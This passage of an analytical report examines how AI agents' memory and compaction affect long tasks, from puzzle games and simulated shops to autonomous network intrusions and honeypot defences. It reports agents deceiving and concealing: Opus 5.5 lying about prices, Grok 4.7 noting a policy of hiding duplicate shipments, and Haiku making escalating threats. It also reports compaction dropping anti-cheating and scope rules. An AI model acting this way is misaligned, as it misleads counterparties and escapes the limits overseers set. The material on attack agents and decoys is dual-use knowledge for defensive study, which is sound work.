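ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting and watching what changes. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the scoring compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people need on a first attempt. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

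Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, had the best verified score, 7.78%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning (the text it writes while working out what to do, which OpenAI doesn't show to users) from one request to the next, and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

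ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The games came from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with the adapter | Cost with notes only | Cost with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
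| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The gap was 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. The adapter cost 34% to 60% less at every effort level, and its runs were about 3.66 times faster overall. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. An agent with only its notes probably spent much of its time working out things it had already worked out.

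Constantin (2026) reported on 6 September, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that ARC Prize had revised five metrics since the launch. However, Constantin gave the same two best scores as the launch-day coverage. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter in December.

### What the comparison isolates

Both harnesses used the same weights and the same games, and Astra solved nearly all of them when the harness preserved its earlier work. So most of what it lost with notes alone must have been information or reasoning that it had produced but not written down.

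ARC Prize's adapter, though, preserved both the hidden reasoning and a compacted version of the conversation, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helped. The results at the lowest setting help a little. With reasoning switched off, Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from keeping the conversation.

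With only its notes, Astra also did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that reasons in private puts less of its thinking into the notes, and the standard harness then discards the private reasoning. A run that kept only the reasoning, or only the conversation, would show whether this is right, but ARC Prize's results don't include one.

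The value of old reasoning also seems to depend on the model. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) removed earlier reasoning from agents' histories before each summary. On tasks that involved reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse.

Astra's compaction differs from the usual kind because the model archives the original text in a searchable form after compressing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). So the adapter may have given Astra a full record to consult as well as a summary, but ARC Prize doesn't mention whether the model used the archive in these games.

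The games are also short and predictable. Human testers got through about nine of them in a 90-minute session. The games are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a rule the agent has understood correctly stays correct. ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can retain what it learns about a small, stable world, but a company's network is large and keeps changing.

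### What good notes leave out

ARC Prize singles out Astra's notes for their precision and for how much information they packed into a few characters. The model invented a shorthand for the games and used it to record where objects were, what each control did, and which moves to make in what order. One entry gave the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing.

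Entries like these cover the current facts and the plan, but not how the model arrived at the plan. The notes probably left out guesses that Astra had tried and rejected, and details that had no obvious use when it saw them. This is partly guesswork, because nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning.

*KVMem* (2026) explains why no method of summarising can avoid this problem entirely. An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Let *H* be the full history and *C(H)* its summary. Because the summary leaves something out, two different histories, *H₁* and *H₂*, can have the same summary, so that *C(H₁) = C(H₂)*. An agent that has only the summary can't tell which history happened.

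For example, one login may fail because the account is gone and another because it was tried during maintenance. If the agent writes "login failed" both times, it can't tell in its next session which is worth retrying. A longer note could distinguish these two histories, but there would always be others that it couldn't.

An agent can at least write notes in a form it can test. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything so far in the game, and the model corrects the program when they are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test on the same games. Some of that gain came from second attempts, since Schema used a higher effort setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better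 score.

Testing of this kind would catch many of the false entries that troubled GTG-1002, because a wrong rule soon conflicts with the log. It would help less with stale entries, because a program could reproduce everything an agent had observed in a network last week and still be wrong today if the defender had changed something overnight.

### How the first shopkeepers failed

The other test began in February 2025, when *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents run businesses. Each model started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. These tasks are easy, and the test was meant to show whether a model could keep doing them.

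The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had a scratchpad and two databases where it could store information for later. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time, and some models got past 200 simulated days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and ended with a net worth of $844, a gain of $344. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

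Many of these failures began with a delivery. The supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the model would try to stock the machine that morning. Sometimes the goods arrived only later in the day, so the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours or checking the stock again would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business was failing. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept appearing, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

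Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order had arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its commands in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed when their memory filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day its memory became full with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it more memory.

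The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine averages are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. Also, an agent has lost almost nothing when its memory first fills up. It loses its oldest text from then on, so failures caused by missing information should come some time later. For seven of the nine models, sales did stop after the memory was full.

The transcripts are better evidence that a full memory was not the main problem. Sonnet's memory took 51 simulated days to fill on average, and its shortest run lasted only about 18, so the delivery email was probably still in memory when the model misread it. Sonnet also wrote long summaries in its external scratchpad every day but never read them back.

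### A simulated year with current models

Current models rarely fail in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores each model on its bank balance at the end. It is harder than the first version because suppliers may cheat the model or go out of business, deliveries can be late and customers demand refunds, but it also provides better tools for notes and reminders. The results below, averaged over several runs for each model, are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026).

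| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

More important for memory, Andon Labs reports that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every model's tool use dropped sharply after about 120 days. Andon Labs changed the tools and the models together, so some of the improvement may be due to the new note-taking tools.

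Andon Labs says a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which is more than the 56 million in the illustrative two-week intrusion. But that is 10,000 tokens or more per message, so the figure probably includes text that the model read many times. A year of shopkeeping probably contains much less new information.

A shop is also easier to keep track of than a network. The model can check its stock and bank balance at any time without raising suspicion. Some of its notes do go out of date, but if it emails a trusted supplier that has closed, it just gets no reply, whereas an intruder's failed login may alert the defender. The balance measures bargaining as well as memory, so Fable 5.1's low score doesn't mean it forgot more than the others.

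Andon Labs writes that current models still "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for each soda and, 13 steps later, told a competitor that it was paying $1.00. The model had the right figure available, so this was deception rather than forgetting. Anyone who finds a false statement in an agent's records would need the same kind of evidence to tell whether the agent lied or misremembered.

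Bad decisions can also persist in notes. Suppliers sometimes sent Grok 4.7 the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this from them. It would have seen that policy again whenever it read the notes.

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 for each one. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. The test measures whether a model can find customers quickly, and three days is too short to learn much about a model's memory.

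### Missing information and misread information

Astra's low scores and Sonnet's breakdowns had different causes. Astra had lost information it produced earlier, and it did almost perfectly when the harness preserved its work. Sonnet very probably had the delivery email in view and treated the expected delivery as if it had already arrived. The record was correct, so a better one would not have prevented that mistake.

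Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by putting the relevant text back into the context window and running the agent again. If the agent now succeeds, it had lacked the information. If it repeats the mistake, it had misread the information or had not seen how to use it, like the penetration-testing agent that found a way past a filter and never used it.

The distinction is less clear when the context is long, because models use facts less well as it fills, as in Deng and colleagues' tests. *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, even though the context still contained all the relevant information. This may be why GPT-4o mini ran its shop worse with a larger memory.

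Newer models have much less trouble with long texts. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million in an OpenAI test where a model has to retrieve passages from a long text. Retrieving a passage on request is easier than noticing during other work that an old passage matters, so these scores don't rule out the kind of failure Sonnet had.

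In an intrusion, the two failures call for different responses. An agent that has lost a password can look for it in a log or steal another. An agent that misreads a routine server restart as a sign that it has been discovered might abandon access that still works, and a more complete log would not prevent this.

### What compaction loses

Compaction can leave an agent without information it needs or with information that is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway through and had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the shortened history and could take no more actions than the original run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude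 Opus 5.

These conditions were severe. An agent that needed one extra action failed the task, so the limit on actions probably accounts for some of the losses. Compaction also kept only a tenth of the text, although even the longest group of tasks had histories averaging about 120,000 tokens, which would fit in a 1-million-token window without compaction. The 56.7% is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from one ordinary compaction.

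The effect of compacting later depended on the kind of task. In web search tasks, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to where progress is stored. A programming agent's work is in files, which it can reread, while a search agent's findings exist only in its history. Even with no summary, the programming agent finished 71.9% of tasks from the three-quarter point.

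This fits Patel's point that a codebase acts as an external memory, and it gives some idea of how much that memory helps. An intruder's map of the network corresponds to the programming files, and its failed attempts correspond to the search findings.

Chen and colleagues also compared summaries with what the agents did next. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that ended early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%). An agent can read such a summary correctly, act sensibly on it and still go wrong, because the record is false and the agent has no obvious reason to check it.

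*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that summaries tend to lose specific numbers and exceptions to general rules before they lose the overall picture. In an intrusion, the overall picture is often of little use without those details. For example, a summary with a note that the agent has an administrator's password is no help if it omits the password itself.

### Rules that disappear

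Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction in much longer tasks, including writing software from scratch and training small AI models. At the lowest threshold they tested, the OpenAI models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average. Earlier compaction did not measurably change the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, had its score on the paper-reproduction tasks fall from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it had to compact most often.

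Instructions survived much less well than scores. In the software tasks, the researchers stated three rules against cheating once, at the start, then counted how many were missing from each summary. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models had been specifically told to keep such constraints when writing summaries.

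These figures are a rough check on the earlier arithmetic of repeated summaries. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and about 36% were left after ten. If every later summary had kept the same share of what remained, only about 3% would have been left. The losses were fastest early on, partly because the models differed so much. On average, Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 of the three rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73.

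*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that an agent's errors should grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake stored in one summary influences what goes into the next. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no such pattern, but GPT-5.3-Codex declined, starting at about eight compactions. The agents in these tasks had a fixed goal and kept their progress in files, so they could recover most of what a summary left out. The prediction may hold better where agents can't recover that information.

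Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with a coding agent. They identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked which ones appeared in the summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A penetration tester's instruction to stay off systems outside the agreed scope is of the second kind. An agent that lost it could keep working competently, with no sign in its progress that the limit was gone.

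Salle and colleagues tried saving a complete copy of the history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where it was. No model did better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the paper-reproduction tasks, where its score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. *You don't need long context* (2026) argues that a long task may require parts of the history without requiring all of it in view. An archive should suit such a task well, but an agent whose summary has dropped a rule may not know to look for it.

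## Decoys and replaced credentials: when an agent's records are wrong

An agent that kept every detail of its history could still end up with wrong notes. Administrators replace passwords, rebuild machines and withdraw access, and each change can make an entry in the agent's notes out of date. Defenders can also plant false information, such as fake passwords and decoy machines, for the agent to find and record.

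### How quickly a list of passwords goes out of date

If an intruder copies 1,000 credentials on the first day and the company replaces a random 5% of its credentials every day, the share of copied credentials that still works after *t* days is 0.95ᵗ. The table shows this share at Mandiant's two median dwell times, with a slower replacement rate for comparison.

| Replaced each day | Still working after 14 days | Still working after 122 days |
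|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 29% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.2% |

At the 5% rate, about 490 of the 1,000 credentials work after two weeks and about two after four months. But if an intruder started with none and collected ten a day, the list would hold 1,220 after 122 days, and about 200 would work. The number of working credentials could not rise much further, because the company would be replacing about ten of them a day, as many as the intruder was adding.

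Real companies change some passwords often and others never, rather than choosing at random. Kutscher reports that attackers have exploited misconfigured identity systems to create administrator accounts that escape password rotation. If 20 of the original 1,000 credentials never changed, about 22 would still work after 122 days instead of two, so late in a long intrusion, most of the working credentials may be ones the company never changes.

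Other changes are harder to notice. Rebuilding a machine can remove a backdoor, move files and change the software without changing the machine's name or address. If an administrator reduces an account's rights but leaves its password alone, the agent can still log in. The login seems to confirm the agent's old note about the account, although the account no longer has access to the data that made it valuable.

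### Planted text against older and newer models

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted misleading text where an intruder would look, such as in log files and web pages. Sometimes they wrote that administrators had fixed every known weakness, and sometimes they listed weaknesses or passwords that didn't exist. They counted a piece of false information as a success if the agent copied it into its written summary of the target. Across all their techniques, the success rate was 55% to 68%, depending on the model.

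The researchers also had PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attack each of 11 practice machines three times with ten planted items and three times without. The agent got in on 19 of the 33 undefended runs and none of the 33 defended ones. It never recovered after getting stuck, but the researchers assumed that no person would step in to help, and people took part in most of the real campaigns.

Clutter caused some of the damage. The researchers started PentestGPT's written task list with one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added worthless ones. When the list reached about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens, the agent picked the right task only about 20% of the time, although that task was still on the list.

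Newer models resist planted text much better. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 three attempts each at 15 web applications, with 200 tool calls per attempt. Without any defence, the models broke into the real application in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. With 13 kinds of planted trick, including several from the 2025 work, they again broke into 29. They ignored six of the tricks because the planted claims didn't fit what they were investigating, and stopped pursuing another five after one or two checks. The two studies used different targets, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

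### Decoys that keep their story straight

AgentSnare itself did much better. It advertises an entrance to a fake server, and a small language model invents files and passwords as the attacking agent explores. A separate program records every invented fact so later answers agree with earlier ones. The table compares AgentSnare with Cowrie, a fake server with scripted responses, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to adapt its responses.

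| Defence | Real applications broken into (of 60) | Claims of success based on decoy evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | not applicable |
| Planted text and files | 29 | not applicable |
| Cowrie | 19 | 29% |
| HoneyLLMd | 13 | 71% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 90% |

The decoy's own record mattered here. In a separate test, GPT-6 Luna invented the decoy's contents. The attacking agent broke into one of 15 real applications when software kept the invented facts consistent, and into four when it didn't. An agent that checks its findings repeatedly will expose a decoy whose output contradicts what it showed earlier, so the defender also has to keep track of what the decoy has shown.

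The agents spent about half of their tool calls on the decoy but kept returning to the real application, so some might have broken in with a much larger budget. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.4 agent that looks for signs of decoys, but this helped only a little. The agent broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defence. It based 78% of its claims of success on decoy evidence, down from 96.5% for GPT-5.4 without the warning.

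*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a less effective adaptive decoy, which gives agents a series of fake responses that build on each other. Across eight agents, it reduced the success rate against the real target only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

### Successful attacks on the wrong machine

A defender can also redirect the attacker instead of trying to hold its interest. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code in advance and plan decoy pages and fake credentials. When a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

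One attacker was another instance of Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
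| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the older tasks were valid, and Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on those tasks with Opus 4.8 as the attacker, so the 20 new tasks are the fairer test. The researchers didn't compare the method with blocking the same visitors, so the results don't show that moving an attacker is better than blocking it.

On 26 of the 60 tasks, ARTEX's attack worked against the copy. An agent in that position could accurately record a successful break-in without having access to the real system. Requiring an agent to test a finding before recording it, as Intentest does, would catch a password the model had invented, but not one the defender had set up to work on a decoy.

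In a test of this defence and an extended version of it, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 task runs. In five of those runs, it correctly identified something else as a decoy in the same report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, but an agent that avoids this mistake can still spend much of its time attacking a copy.

### Why a planted entry can outlast genuine ones

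A later session has little reason to doubt a planted password, as with one the model invented, because the note may not say which file it came from or mention anything odd around it. If the agent rereads that file, it finds the same planted text, which seems to confirm the note.

Planted credentials also don't have to expire. Suppose an intruder steals 1,000 genuine credentials along with ten fake ones that log in to a decoy. Each day the company replaces 5% of the stolen genuine credentials that still work, but leaves the fakes in place. On the first day, 1% of the working credentials are fake. After 122 days, about 12 still work, and ten of them are fake. If 20 genuine credentials had never changed, the fakes would still make up nearly a third. The longer an agent relies on an old list, the more likely a working password leads to a decoy.

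ARTEX stores its findings in a database, and Roh and colleagues ran all of its attacks on one installation without clearing the database. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, ARTEX retrieved records from other tasks. In 22 of those runs, some records came from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability and could include fake credentials from that attack. The researchers couldn't tell whether the old records helped or misled the agent.

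Nobody appears to have tested decoys against an agent over weeks. ARTEX had 25 minutes per defended task, and AgentSnare's attackers had 200 tool calls. The idea that planted entries grow more harmful with time follows from how records work, but it has no direct experimental support.

### What rechecking can and cannot fix

An agent can test its entries before relying on them, and it needs to check only those it is about to use. This works for many stale entries, but finding a working password takes more attempts as the list ages. The agent needs about two attempts on average if half of the list still works, but about 500 if only 0.2% does. The defender can log every failed attempt.

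An attacker can succeed even when its activity is visible. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that used ARTEX, made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. Most of the targeting failed, but Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. If 5% of credentials were replaced each day, less than 1% of the credentials on a list would go stale in that time, so stale entries are mainly a problem for intruders who stay longer.

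Rechecking a planted credential can make things worse, because using it raises the alarm. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) measured this with a small 4-billion-parameter model attacking a test service that leaked a real key.

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
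| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, even without a fake key. Adding the fake key also let defenders detect intruders, and it worked because it sat where the real key had been. In an earlier exploratory run, a somewhat larger model ignored optional decoys and used the real key. Ghifiardi also found a risk for defenders who use AI agents, as one legitimate agent chose the "leaked" key over its own and lost access.

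Distrusting everything doesn't work either. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added a warning about their planted text to GPT-4o's standing instructions, the text succeeded only about 1% of the time. But the agent also rejected 94% of the genuine material, which made it nearly useless for penetration testing.

### The record as evidence

An agent's notes can help investigators who obtain them. If the victim has already deleted its logs from the start of a long intrusion, the notes may still list the machines, accounts and dates involved. A unique fake password in the notes would also show which network it came from and, if the defender changed the password regularly, roughly when the agent found it.

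Investigators have already used material of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Mandiant could describe a criminal group's prompt, its agents' instructions and the written playbooks that directed the theft. METR could trace the false belief behind the Hugging Face attack because the agents had discussed it on their message board. Agents may also leave evidence outside their notes. The security company Elastic lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including encryption keys left behind and actions repeated after they had succeeded. Agents may have repeated them because they had lost context or because several were working in parallel.

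Decoys can also collect evidence about the attacker. AgentTrap got agents to reveal their own API keys in 18.8% of runs, and a model provider could use such a key to find the account behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) presents a method for identifying which model and harness an attacker is using.

An agent's records need checking before anyone relies on them. An investigator who trusted ARTEX's reports would count planted secrets as real losses, and GTG-1002's notes may have included credentials that Claude had invented. Investigators may also be unable to get notes kept on the attacker's own machines, as was apparently the case in most of the published campaigns.

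### What ended the published operations

Providers and victims mostly stopped these operations by taking away something the attackers needed. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. Google disabled accounts and other assets in several campaigns, according to SecurityBrief. At Hugging Face, the agents lost access on 13 July, and the company later fixed both weaknesses that had let them in. OpenAI took its agents' shared store offline earlier that month, but the agents soon rebuilt it.

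Disconnecting one victim's system doesn't necessarily end a campaign. ConnectWise, an IT management software company, suspended its cloud backup service after Storm-0940's attack, but Microsoft said in October that the group was still using the same techniques against hundreds of other organisations. ARTEX's author withdrew the software that month because of the abuse, though anyone with a copy could still run it.

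None of these accounts describes an operation that ended because of a decoy or an out-of-date record. But withdrawing an intruder's access makes many of its records out of date at once. The intruder may still have an accurate map of the network and a list of what failed, but it needs a new way in before either is of much use.

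## The AI Security Institute's test networks: intrusions that take hours

An intruder that finishes within hours has little to write down, and its notes have little time to go out of date. If AI agents can take over a well-defended network that quickly, their trouble remembering things over weeks may not protect anyone. Some of the best evidence on their speed comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks and defences, and measures how far a model can get in one without human help.

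### The Last Ones

AISI's test network The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network) and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has deliberately left a route for it to find.

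In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the increase could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

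The models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit. This is mildly encouraging evidence about memory, because an agent that steadily lost track of its earlier findings would probably have levelled off sooner. It doesn't explain why the weaker models stopped. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and that you can't tell which from the number of steps completed. Deng and colleagues had to examine failed attempts to separate those causes.

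AISI also runs shorter, self-contained tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so AISI can't tell from them how sharply the model's reliability would fall on longer tasks.

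### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave the first results from its hardest test network so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. AISI planted no route for the models to find. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

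The run times and costs below come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

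*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A different harness might also have helped, as one did when Sol played Zeng and colleagues' puzzle games.

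### How much the runs had to remember

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. That is more than the 56 million in the illustrative two-week intrusion, but, as with Vending-Bench, the total probably counts the same text many times because the model reread it. If the agent reread its whole window at every step, and the window held 200,000 tokens on average, 73.1 million tokens would cover only about 365 steps, or one every two and a half minutes. A window that grew steadily from empty to 400,000 tokens would have that average, and the agent would never have to compact it.

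At the other extreme, if all 73.1 million tokens were new text, they would fill a 1-million-token window 73 times. The agent would have had to take in about 1,300 new tokens every second for 15 hours. That is hard to believe, so most of the total was probably rereading, but the token count alone isn't enough to determine how often, if ever, the agent had to compact its history.

AISI says in its technical report that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they had learned from different systems. To combine findings, an agent has to keep what it learned on one machine available until it becomes useful on another. Both Astra models evidently did this well enough to finish, and if they lost anything important, they either recovered it or worked around the loss.

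The table uses the earlier arithmetic to show how much a short run helps, with the same assumptions that an agent fills its window every six hours and that each summary keeps 95% of the facts in the previous one.

| Length of the operation | Summaries | Earliest facts still available |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours 18 minutes | 0 | 100% |
| 15.4 hours | 2 | 90% |
| 42.6 hours | 7 | 70% |
| 14 days | 56 | 6% |

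The network also has less time to change. A company that replaced 5% of its passwords every day would replace only about 3% of them during a 15.4-hour run.

### The conditions of the test

AISI turned off the safeguards that make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested had.

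Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alerts. In a real company, a responder might have cut the agent off in the third hour. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI treats the runs as starting from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The 15.4 hours may therefore leave out much of the work of getting in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately in the next version.

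The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, so the models had less to explore but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

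Irregular, another evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this model, the older of the two successful ones, consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In AISI's tests, every completed run by GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a more secure network. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the evaluators used different targets and AISI's models had the accidental head start. But they make it risky to assume that every well-defended company would be taken over in two days.

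### The case that speed is enough

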